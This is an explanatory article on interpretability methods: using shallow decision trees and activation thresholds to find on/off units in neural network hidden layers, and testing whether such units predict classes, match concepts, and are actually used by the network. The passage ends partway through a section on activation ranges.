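# Decision trees and thresholds on hidden activations: finding on/off units in neural networks and testing whether they are real features

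## Hidden activations, decision trees and what would count as a real feature

A neural network that classifies photographs, sentences or medical records computes many intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, between its input and its output. Anyone running the network can read these numbers, but each stage has hundreds or thousands of them, with nothing to indicate what each one represents. One way to narrow them down is to train a small decision tree on them. The tree picks a few numbers that separate the classes well and compares each with a threshold, giving a yes or a no. The result looks like a short list of switches inside the network. The tree alone cannot show whether these switches are part of how the network works or only by-products of fitting the tree.

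The intermediate numbers come in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, the output layer holds a score for each class, and everything in between is a hidden layer. A hidden layer consists of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by weights, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function g:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

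The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, which then stay fixed while the activations change from one input to the next. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) lists three popular choices of g: the sigmoid, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1; the hyperbolic tangent, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1; and the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Image networks also contain convolutional kernels, small filters that slide across the picture and give one number at every position. Averaging those numbers, or keeping only the largest, gives a single activation per kernel, so the kernel can be treated like any other unit.

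Now take an invented network that sorts photographs into birds, cats and dogs, with 256 units in its last hidden layer. A decision tree trained on those 256 activations might look like this:

```
if unit 12 is at most 0.8:               bird
otherwise, if unit 47 is at most 0.3:    cat
otherwise:                               dog
```

To classify a photograph, one follows the tree's branches from the top down to a label. If unit 12 outputs 1.9 and unit 47 outputs 0.1, the photograph is labelled a cat. The split thresholds are 0.8 for unit 12 and 0.3 for unit 47, and a unit is on above its threshold and off otherwise. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off gives the photograph the on/off code 10. The code would be the same if unit 12 had output 0.9, because the tree uses only whether each activation is above its threshold. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction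 between the sign of each activation and its absolute size.

If this tree labels new photographs about as well as the network does, then one bit from each of just two of the 256 numbers is enough for the task. To see what the layer contains, a researcher can sort the photographs by their four possible codes and look at them. Somewhat larger trees are still small enough to inspect this way. A tree with d levels compares at most d activations for any one input and has at most 2ᵈ − 1 splits in total, so a tree with three levels leaves at most seven units to examine.

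The idea comes out of rule extraction, the attempt to turn a trained network into readable rules that give nearly the same answers. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first such method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, then interest declined until deep networks revived it. A taxonomy from 1995 sorts the methods by how much of the network's internal structure they use. "Decompositional" methods derive rules for each hidden and output unit and combine them into rules that run from inputs to outputs. "Pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and fit rules to its inputs and outputs alone. The best-known of these is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It labels examples with the network's own answers, generates further examples where a split needs them, and grows a tree over the input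 features without reading any hidden units. Craven and Shavlik also pointed out that several methods from 1988 to 1993 assumed that a simple threshold unit could stand in for each hidden unit. The on/off description therefore began as a simplification that made the search for rules manageable. CRED (2001) and its extension to deeper networks, DeepRED, fitted decision trees inside the network instead. Deep networks still received little attention for years, and DeepRED was the only one of the 14 algorithms tabulated in Hailesilassie's *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) that targeted them. A single tree on hidden activations also uses the network's internal structure, but it only links units to classes and doesn't show what in the input turns the units on.

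### Accuracy and fidelity

Accuracy and fidelity are two ways to score such a tree, and the two scores can differ. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the tree gives the correct label. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same label as the network, whether or not that label is right. Training the tree on the true labels favours accuracy, while training it on the network's outputs favours fidelity.

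Ten inputs are enough to show the difference:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Network | dog | dog | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| Tree | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | cat | cat |

Out of ten inputs, the network gets 1 and 2 wrong and the tree gets 9 and 10 wrong, so both have an accuracy of 80%. But they disagree on those four inputs, so the tree's fidelity is only 60%. If the tree had instead made the same mistakes as the network, its accuracy would still be 80%, but its fidelity would be 100%. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the tree reproduces the network's behaviour.

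The same thing happens with real data. On a heart-disease data set, Craven and Shavlik's networks reached an accuracy of 84.5% and the extracted trees 81.8%. On a set of DNA sequences, where the task was to recognise promoters (the stretches where the reading of a gene begins), the figures were 90.6% and 87.6%. The trees lost about three points in both cases, but their fidelity was 94.1% for the heart patients and only 85.7% for the DNA. Because there are only two possible answers, promoter or not, exactly one of tree and network is right whenever they differ. It follows from the three DNA percentages that the trees were wrong on nearly 9% of the sequences where the networks were right, and right on nearly 6% where the networks were wrong. Most of this cancels out in the accuracy figures, so judged by accuracy alone, the two sets of trees would seem about equally good copies.

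*NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method that decomposes a network completely into a list of rules. The list always agrees with the network, so it has exactly the same accuracy.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A tree that splits on one unit at a time works best if the network keeps separate features in separate units, and superposition is a well-known reason to doubt that it does. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog", with its own direction in the space of activations. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The smallest example in Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, stores two yes/no features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, and −1 that only the second is. Zero means neither or both, but this ambiguity matters little if the features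 are rare. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) observes that when a layer has more features than units, the pigeonhole principle rules out a separate unit for each feature, so some units must respond to several. Small artificial networks certainly behave this way, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still treat superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. Units that respond to several unrelated things are common in these models, but they can also arise when there are enough units for every feature. For example, if two features have directions at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the units, each unit responds to both features even though the features do not overlap.

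A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a longer list of numbers z, the latents, and then rebuilds h from that list. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D is the part that does the rebuilding. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the second penalises active latents, so that only a few latents are nonzero for any given input. Many latents are easier to name than the original units. They have faults of their own, though. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S which may stay off for the word "short", because a latent specific to "short" has taken over part of its direction. The rebuilt activations also lose information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a 2024 experiment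 in which researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

### Three claims about a unit

Suppose that unit 12 sits at the top of the tree, as it does in the example with the birds. It is tempting to say that the network has a "mammal neuron". That phrase runs together three claims, which need different evidence:

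1. The unit predicts the class. Knowing whether it is on makes it easier to guess the label of an input that played no part in building the tree.
2. The unit matches a nameable concept. It is on when something that people have a word for, such as fur, is present, and off when it is absent.
3. The network uses the unit. An intervention, which changes the unit's value inside the running network, changes the output in the way the claim implies.

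Whether a unit counts as a real feature depends on how many tests it must pass. Barez and colleagues require a feature's activation to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. In their example, a neuron's activation is high on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise, and manipulating the neuron pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related things. They conclude that the neuron corresponds to blue only after establishing both. A decision tree fitted to class labels does not test either condition.

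A unit can predict a class without representing the concept the class is named after, because many things in a data set occur together. Sharkey and colleagues note that some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A unit that responded to fingers could appear near the top of a decision tree for "fish" and predict the class very accurately, but the class label would suggest the wrong name for it. Looking at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly is an obvious remedy, but a weak one on its own. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, human annotators gave the same direction in activation space very different meanings depending on which collection of text the examples came from. There may also be no name to find, since a network can rely on a distinction for which people have no word. Each claim therefore requires more evidence than the one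 before it, but a unit can satisfy the third without satisfying the second.

Showing that the network uses a concept is harder still, because a unit can carry information that the rest of the network ignores. Unit 12 affects the three class scores only through its outgoing weights. If those weights are all zero, or if they add the same amount to every class score, then forcing the unit on or off cannot change the label, however closely the unit tracks fur. The network may take the same information from another unit. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on hidden activations, have the same problem. Shi and colleagues stress that the network need not use a feature just because people can describe it well. They also report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A high score on those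 evaluations is therefore poor evidence that training put the feature there, let alone that the network uses it. Their own scale has six levels, from "some decoder can extract this from the activations" to "this account predicts what happens under changes it was not fitted to". They say that the levels mark different commitments and that meeting one does not imply meeting the next.

A tree can have high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the network's, without relying on the same units as the network. The tree is trained on a table with one row per input, which contains the activations and a label but not the units' outgoing weights. If two units had identical activations on every input and only one was connected to the output, the tree would have no basis for choosing the connected one.

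## How a shallow tree selects a few units

To build the tree's training table, a researcher runs the trained network on a set of labelled inputs and records the activations of one layer, usually a late one, with a column for each unit. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that automates the whole procedure, typically on a layer close to the output. Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018), in *YASENN*, fit a separate tree to each layer because a single tree given every layer may use only the last ones, whose activations are the most closely tied to the network's answer.

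To compare units, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group of inputs is. The most common one is Gini impurity. If pₖ is the share of a group S that belongs to class k, then

G(S) = Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

This is the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, give different classes. It is 0 for a group with a single class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. A candidate split consists of one unit and one threshold. It sends the inputs at or below the threshold to a left group L and the rest to a right group R, and its score is the fall in impurity, with each side weighted by its size:

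fall = G(S) − (n_L/n)·G(L) − (n_R/n)·G(R)

The algorithm scores every unit at every threshold that would divide the inputs differently. Moving a threshold within the gap between two neighbouring activations doesn't change the division, so the algorithm needs to try only one threshold per gap, usually the midpoint. With 256 units and 1,000 inputs, there are at most 256 × 999 = 255,744 candidate splits. The candidate that reduces impurity most becomes the top split, or root. The algorithm then repeats the search separately on each side, where it may choose a different unit, and stops splitting a group when the group reaches the depth limit or contains only one class. Each final group, called a leaf, takes the label of its most common class.

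This is the CART (classification and regression trees) algorithm. *Decision Trees*, a manual page for the scikit-learn software library, suggests starting with a depth of three and at least five inputs per leaf. It also recommends balancing the classes, since a very common class otherwise dominates the impurity. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) builds its trees from on/off codes alone and gives the classes equal weight because some have many more distinct codes than others.

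### A worked example

Take eight inputs, four from each class, and two units:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The root impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Splitting unit A at 1.5 puts all of class 1 on the left and all of class 2 on the right. Both sides have an impurity of 0, so the split reduces impurity by the full 0.5.

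Unit B's best threshold is 1.0. The left group then contains the four inputs from class 1 and also input 6, so its impurity is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The other three inputs form a pure group on the right. The weighted impurity is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.2, so impurity falls by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The tree therefore splits on A at 1.5 and stops, because both groups are then pure. Unit B does not appear in the tree, although B alone would classify seven of the eight inputs correctly.

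A third unit, A′, nearly copies A. Its activations are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 1.3 for class 1, and 1.7, 1.9, 1.8 and 2.4 for class 2. A′ also separates the classes perfectly at 1.5, so it reduces the impurity by 0.5, the same as A, and the two units tie. Lemaître (2018) explained on scikit-learn's mailing list, in *How does the random state influence the decision tree splits?*, that the program shuffles the units before searching them and keeps the first one it finds in a tie. Two runs on the same table can therefore select different units.

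### Testing on held-out inputs

Eight inputs are too few to show that A is related to the classes. Suppose a unit's activations are unrelated to the class and never tie. The four inputs of class 2 can then fall among the eight ranks in 70 equally likely ways, and two of these (all at the top or all at the bottom) allow a perfect split. The unit therefore has a 1 in 35 chance of splitting the classes perfectly, and in a layer of 256 such units, about seven would do so on average. For this reason, the last step of the procedure is to score the finished tree on held-out inputs, which played no part in choosing its units or thresholds.

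The danger is much greater in large models. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman tried their tool on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 497 pictures of cars and trucks and 263,168 activations per picture. The tree predicted whether CLIP would classify a picture correctly. One path through the tree had six conditions, and CLIP was right about every training picture that met them but only 67% of the test pictures that did.

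Even that figure overstates the rule's value, because picking test pictures at random would have worked just as well. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test pictures correctly, which is also 67%. The held-out result therefore gives no evidence that the six units track CLIP's mistakes, although Gopinath and colleagues see potential in these rules. With 348 training pictures, the search for the first split alone had up to 91 million candidates, so some were bound to look good by chance.

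### True labels or the network's predictions

A researcher can replace the true labels in the table with the network's predictions. The search works the same way, but it now selects units that separate the network's predicted classes, even where those predictions are wrong. Suppose the network wrongly assigns input 4 to class 2. Unit A still separates the two predicted classes perfectly, but the gap is now between 0.3 and 1.4, so the threshold moves from 1.5 to 0.85. The tree trained on true labels has an accuracy of 8 out of 8 and a fidelity of 7 out of 8, while the tree trained on predictions has an accuracy of 7 out of 8 and a fidelity of 8 out of 8. Both trees select unit A, but A counts as on for input 4 only in the tree trained on predictions.

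Fitting the tree to the network's predictions means the inputs need no human labels. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, used predictions because they wanted rules about the network's behaviour. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, used the true classes even though they aimed to mimic the network. Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, removed misclassified inputs before fitting, so the predictions matched the true classes for all remaining inputs. The choice matters little for an accurate network, because the predictions and true classes rarely differ. On handwritten digits, at most 4% of Formica and colleagues' inputs were misclassified.

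A third option is to fit the tree to the network's raw class scores. Zharov and colleagues prefer this because converting scores to probabilities discards information, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The target is then a set of numbers, so squared error replaces Gini impurity.

### How many units a tree can select

The limit of 2ᵈ − 1 splits for a tree with d levels comes from adding up the levels. The top level has one split, the second at most two, the third at most four, and level d at most 2ᵈ⁻¹:

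1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵈ⁻¹ = 2ᵈ − 1

The number of classes also sets a minimum number of splits. A tree starts as a single leaf, and each split replaces one leaf with two, so a tree with s splits has s + 1 leaves. Each leaf has only one label, so a tree that can output K classes needs at least K leaves and K − 1 splits. A tree with d levels of splits has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so it also needs at least log₂K levels. For ten digits, that means at least nine splits and four levels. Hada and colleagues fitted a tree to 16 classes with the minimum 16 leaves and 15 splits.

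These limits apply to the number of splits. A tree may use fewer units than splits because it can split on the same unit several times with different thresholds. If each unit has only one threshold, n units produce at most 2ⁿ on/off combinations, so separating K classes takes at least log₂K units.

Without a depth limit, a tree trained on activations can use far more than a handful of units. Formica and colleagues built a separate tree for each property of a digit image, such as "is a 7" or "contains a circle", kept only pure leaves, and turned the path to the largest one into a rule. On the digits, these rules had 23.4 conditions on average. The rule for circles had 52 and covered only 30% of the test images with a circle. Precision, the share of covered images that had the property, averaged 99.6%. Formica and colleagues consider the rules compact enough for engineers to interpret, but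 a rule with 52 conditions is not a short list of on/off units. A shallow tree avoids such long rules by accepting somewhat mixed leaves.

### Units that matter only together

CART is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best immediate split at each node and never revises it. This fails when two units predict the class only in combination. In the standard example, exclusive or (XOR), an input belongs to class 2 when exactly one of units P and Q is on, and to class 1 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, each class makes up half of the inputs with P on and half of those with P off. Splitting on P therefore leaves the impurity at 0.5, and so does splitting on Q. Yet a tree that splits on P and then splits both branches on Q classifies every input correctly.

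In a real sample the proportions are never exactly even, so some candidate split always reduces impurity slightly, often one on an irrelevant unit. Kohler, Akrour and Preux show in *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) that the first greedy split on XOR data is effectively random, so a greedy tree of depth two fails even though a perfect tree of that depth exists. According to *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023), this first split is also likely to be near the edge of the data. On a hidden layer, such a split would pick out a unit that is on (or off) for very few inputs, which is easy to mistake for a detector of something rare.

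More data is not always a practical remedy. In *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) studied m independent on/off units, each on half the time, with a target that depends on only a few of them. They proved that for targets like XOR, the number of inputs a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with m, while an exhaustive search over trees needs a number that grows only with log m. The greedy tree has difficulty with an XOR of P and Q because splitting on either unit helps only after a split on the other.

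Their condition for success shows which joint effects are harmless. If each unit is written as −1 when off and +1 when on, XOR becomes the product x₁x₂, and any target is a weighted sum of such products. Except for special combinations of coefficients, greedy trees succeed if the products can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new unit. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ meets this condition. Unit 3 has no effect on its own, but its effect becomes detectable after the tree splits on units 1 and 2. If the first term shrinks to αx₁ with a small α, the number of inputs needed grows at least like 1/α², up to the exponential limit.

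Pure XOR should be less of a problem in the last hidden layer than in earlier ones, because the network's output scores are weighted sums of that layer's activations. If the network separates two classes perfectly, the difference between their scores is positive for every input of one class and negative for every input of the other. The average of this difference therefore varies between the classes, which requires the average activation of at least one unit to vary too. Some threshold on that unit must then reduce the impurity, though the reduction may be tiny if the difference is spread over hundreds of units.

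Algorithms that search for the best tree as a whole avoid the greedy mistake, but finding an optimal tree is NP-hard. In practice, this limits exact searches on continuous activations to very shallow trees. The gain in accuracy also tends to be small. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which optimal trees of up to four levels had 1–2% higher test accuracy than greedy trees of the same depth. Those comparisons do not measure how often the two kinds of tree choose different units.

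### Correlated units and unstable trees

A more common problem is that when two units are near-copies, the tree splits on one and leaves out the other. In the example, once the tree has split on A, every group is pure, so splitting on A′ can't improve the tree. A unit can therefore carry information about the class even if the tree leaves it out. One way to look for such units is to delete the chosen unit's column and fit the tree again. In the example, the tree selects A′ after A is deleted, and B after both are deleted.

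Small changes in the data can also decide which of two similar units the tree selects. If we add a ninth input from class 1, with an activation of 1.65 in A and 1.55 in A′, A can no longer separate the classes, because input 5 from class 2 has an activation of only 1.6. A′ still can, with a threshold between 1.55 and 1.7, so the tree selects A′ where the two units previously tied. A different split at the root also changes the groups in which the algorithm searches for every later split, which is why scikit-learn's manual warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree.

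It is hard to say how unstable trees on hidden activations are in practice. Formica and colleagues repeated their analysis of a network for lymphoma images with five different training and test splits. The average share of relevant test images that the rules covered ranged from 67% to 90%, while average precision stayed between 97% and 100%. But they trained a new network each time, so part of the variation may come from the networks. These figures also measure the rules' performance, which can stay the same when the selected units change. A more direct test would keep the network fixed, refit the tree on random subsets of the inputs, and count how often the tree selects each unit.

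### Comparison with sparse linear probes

A sparse linear probe also selects a few units, but adds up their activations instead of testing them one after another. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k nonzero weights. It computes

score = b + Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ, with at most k of the wᵢ different from zero

and predicts that a feature is present if the score is high enough. Choosing the best k units is again a hard search: 256 units contain 2,763,520 different sets of three. A common shortcut is to rank units by the difference between their average activations in the two classes, keep the top k, and then fit the weights. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use it to find the sparse-autoencoder latents that best match a given concept, with k set to 1, 2 or 5.

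In the worked example the average of A rises from 0.5 in class 1 to 1.925 in class 2, a difference of 1.425. The difference for B is 0.925, so this ranking also prefers A. The two methods can part ways, however:

- Multiplying every activation of B by ten raises its difference to 9.25 and puts it first. The tree's choice stays the same, because the threshold grows with the activations and the groups do not change.
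- With A′ in the table, ranking by averages selects both near-copies before B. The tree uses one and hides the other.
- If class 2 occupies a middle range of one unit, with class 1 both above and below it, two splits on that unit separate the classes. A linear probe on that unit cannot.
- If hundreds of units each carry a little evidence, a probe with a large k can add it up, whereas a shallow tree has too few splits.

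Neither method reliably finds an XOR pair. P and Q each have the same average activation in both classes, and a linear probe couldn't compute XOR even when given the right two units. Gurnee and colleagues also use an algorithm that provably finds the best set of units for small k, but to save time they first discard units whose averages differ little between classes, which would remove P and Q.

Both methods perform worse when restricted to few units. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to latents on 113 classification tasks and found that average performance improved with more latents. They settled on 16 latents for probes that people could read and 128 for better predictions.

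### Oblique splits

An oblique split combines the two approaches. An ordinary split compares one activation with a threshold, while an oblique split tests a weighted sum:

if w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ + b ≥ 0, go right; otherwise, go left

An oblique split is sparse if most of its weights are zero. A tree with a single sparse oblique split is the same as a sparse linear probe, and a deeper tree applies different probes in different branches.

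The benefit of oblique splits is clearest when the classes depend on a sum of activations. Suppose that an input belongs to class 2 whenever a₁ + a₂ exceeds 2. One oblique split, with both weights equal to 1 and b = −2, separates the classes exactly. Ordinary splits can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase, and each step needs another split. They have the same difficulty when a concept's direction doesn't line up with individual units. Weighted sums also help when activations are correlated, as Zharov and colleagues point out, because a split can combine overlapping units instead of choosing between them. Hada and colleagues use oblique trees because, they argue, ordinary trees small enough to read are too inaccurate to mimic any but very small networks.

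An oblique tree's list of switches is harder to read because each on/off state depends on a weighted sum, and individual units no longer have their own thresholds. A unit can be strongly active while the sum stays below zero because other units with negative weights outweigh it. The 16-class tree has only 15 such switches, but together they use 408 of the layer's 8,192 units.

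## Choosing the threshold between on and off

A decision tree chooses each unit and its threshold together. Many other methods set one threshold per unit in advance, usually without using the class labels, and keep only the resulting ones and zeros. A badly placed threshold can then make an informative unit useless to any tree fitted afterwards. The table lists six rules for setting the threshold, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a unit's activations over the training data.

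| Rule | The unit is on if | Works best if |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a > 0 | the unit outputs exactly 0 when its feature is absent |
| Midpoint | a > (min + max)/2 | activations cluster near both ends of the range, without outliers |
| Mean | a > μ | there are two clusters of similar size |
| Mean plus k standard deviations | a > μ + kσ | the "on" activations are rare and stand far above the rest |
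| Top quantile | a > T, where P(a > T) = q | the feature is present in a known share q of inputs |
| Tree | a > t, where t gives the largest fall in impurity | the classes lie mostly on opposite sides of one value |

The zero rule suits ReLU units, which often output exactly 0. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) gives it as an option for such units, alongside a percentile computed separately for each neuron. The zero rule fails if a unit stays slightly positive when its feature is absent, and it is useless for sigmoid units, whose outputs are always above 0.

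The midpoint depends only on the lowest and highest activations, so a single outlier can move it a long way. The mean uses every activation, but it lies too close to the larger cluster if the clusters differ in size. Suppose that 95% of a unit's activations cluster around 0 and 5% around 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean is 0.05, so nearly a third of the inputs in the lower cluster count as on. Adding one overall standard deviation, which is 0.24 here, raises the threshold to 0.29 and removes almost all of these errors. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) uses the plain mean for convolutional kernels, and NeSyFOLD also has a mean-based rule.

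Setting the threshold at a top quantile of a unit's activations fixes how often the unit is on. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) sets each unit's threshold so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all positions in all images, exceed it. Every unit is then on equally often, no matter how common its feature is.

### The rules applied to units A and B

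The two units from the worked example show how much the choice matters. The table gives each rule's threshold and how many of the eight inputs it classifies correctly if "on" means class 2.

| Rule | Threshold for A | Correct | Threshold for B | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Midpoint | 1.2 | 7 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Mean | 1.21 | 7 | 0.69 | 6 |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 2.04 | 5 | 1.44 | 6 |
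| Top quarter | 1.9 | 6 | 1.3 | 6 |
| Tree | 1.5 | 8 | 1.0 | 7 |

Unit A's lowest activation is 0.1, so the zero rule counts it as on for all eight inputs. The resulting bit never changes, so it carries no information about the class, and a tree given only this bit could not split on A. But a threshold of 1.5 on A separates the classes perfectly. The zero rule works much better for unit B, which outputs exactly 0 for half of the inputs. A researcher who applied the rule to both units would wrongly conclude that B is more informative.

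A quantile threshold can also match the tree on unit A. If the top half of the activations count as on, the threshold falls between 1.4 and 1.6 and classifies all eight inputs correctly. But this works only because exactly half of the inputs belong to class 2.

### How much one bit keeps

Variance gives a measure of what is lost that doesn't depend on the labels. Replace each activation by the average activation on its side of the threshold, and compare the variance of these replacements with the original variance. If p is the share of inputs with the unit on, and m_on and m_off are the two averages, then

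share of variance kept = p(1 − p)(m_on − m_off)² / σ²

Take a unit with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and split it at its mean. Half of the inputs are on each side, and the two averages lie σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, above and below the mean. The share kept is therefore

¼ × (2σ√(2/π))² / σ² = 2/π ≈ 64%

No other threshold does better for a Gaussian unit. The share falls to 44% when the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, and to 4% when only the top 0.5% of activations count as on.

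A unit might instead have two equally common clusters of activations, centered at 0 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The distance between the clusters contributes ¼ × 1² = 0.25 to the variance, and the spread within them contributes 0.1² = 0.01. A threshold at 0.5 therefore keeps 0.25/0.26, or about 96%, of the variance. This unit's activations are nearly binary, so its on/off state summarizes them well. For the Gaussian unit, more than a third of the variance lies within the two groups on either side of the threshold.

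But the threshold that keeps the most variance may not be the one that best separates the classes. The tree's threshold of 1.5 keeps 75% of unit A's variance, while a threshold of 1.2 keeps 91% because it falls in the widest gap in A's activations, between 0.3 and 1.4. However, the 1.2 threshold misclassifies input 4, which belongs to class 1 even though its activation of 1.4 is closer to those of class 2. The tree's threshold classifies input 4 correctly, but separates it from the activations nearest to it.

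### Checking for two clusters

The first check on an on/off unit is therefore whether its activations form two separated clusters. A histogram over all inputs, ignoring the labels, should have two peaks with few activations between them. A second check is to move the threshold slightly and count how many inputs change state. For the unit with clusters at 0 and 1, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes about 3 inputs in 100,000. For a Gaussian unit, a shift of the same size relative to σ, centred on the mean, changes about 16% of inputs.

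The share of variance kept can mislead if one cluster is rare. With only 1% of inputs in the upper cluster, it drops from 96% to about 50%, although the clusters are as far apart as before. Two peaks also don't guarantee a high share if they overlap. If two equal Gaussians have centres four of their own standard deviations apart, a threshold halfway between them keeps 81% of the variance. At two standard deviations, where the peaks merge into one, it keeps 68%, barely more than for a single Gaussian.

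Units in language models often look more like overlapping bell curves than switches. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations separately for each class of text, such as sports or business news. In Llama-3.2-3B, between 91% and nearly 100% of units, depending on the data set, were close enough to Gaussian within a class to pass their test. The test is loose, because it allows the cumulative distribution to differ from a Gaussian's by up to 10 percentage points. Two equal clusters four standard deviations apart would just pass. But such clusters would have a kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, of about 1.7. The paper reports averages between 3.2 and 4.0, much closer to the Gaussian value of 3.

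These figures describe one class at a time, so a unit can still have two clusters overall if its average differs enough between classes. In the examples from Llama, the classes overlapped least in the most strongly activated units and most in the most weakly activated ones. In GPT-2, they overlapped substantially in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6. Late layers are therefore a better place to look for on/off units, but each unit still needs to be checked. Polarisation creates the two clusters by retraining a network so that its units sit near the two ends of their range.

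### Thresholds fitted to labels

A tree can overfit a threshold even when the unit is chosen in advance. If a unit is unrelated to the class and there are eight inputs, four from each class, some threshold classifies at least seven inputs correctly in 16 of the 70 possible orderings, or 23%. A threshold set in advance at the median reaches that score in only 2 of the 70, or 3%. Searching for the best threshold therefore makes such a score about eight times as likely by chance, so a result like unit B's seven out of eight is weak evidence on its own.

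A fitted threshold can also depend on a single input. For example, relabelling input 4 moved unit A's threshold from 1.5 to 0.85. Rules that don't use labels avoid this overfitting but may miss the boundary between the classes. The problem is mostly harmless when the activations form two well-separated clusters that match the classes, since any threshold in the gap gives the same on/off states.

The remedy is again to test on held-out inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) likewise recommends scoring a unit's explanation on separate data from that used to produce it.

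### Units with more than two states

A tree may split on the same unit more than once. With thresholds at 0.5 and 1.5, for example, the unit can be low, middle or high. Written as two bits, these states are 00, 10 and 11, since an activation above 1.5 is also above 0.5. Two separate units could also produce 01. In general, t thresholds on one unit give t + 1 states. With several thresholds, "on" doesn't fully describe an activation above the lowest one. If the thresholds are in different branches of the tree, the same activation can count as on in one branch and off in another.

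A tree may use several thresholds on one unit because the unit varies smoothly and the class depends on how large the activation is. The tree then approximates a slope with steps. Extra steps recover much of what a single bit loses. With the best possible thresholds, three states preserve about 81% of a Gaussian unit's variance and four preserve about 88%.

Another reason is that a unit may respond to different things at different activation levels. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) divided the nonzero activations of units in image networks into five ranges and searched for the concepts that best matched each range. One unit matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Another matched streets in every range, but in more and more specific settings as its activation rose.

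The high scores of the lowest ranges are not evidence of a learned concept. Their labels had the highest overlap with the activations, with an average score of 0.27 against 0.09 for the highest range, but 93% of the lowest ranges in one network had generic labels such as "black or blue or grey", and the search returned the same kind of label for untrained networks. In the third range and above, at most about 1% of labels were generic, so the middle ranges are harder to dismiss. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time, masking any of the three middle ranges changed 12–13% of the network's predictions, and masking the highest changed 14%. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) also found that lower activations, which a single high threshold treats as off, matter for predictions.

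For language models, Haider and colleagues replace the single threshold with a range for each concept c:

μ_c − 2.5σ_c ≤ a ≤ μ_c + 2.5σ_c

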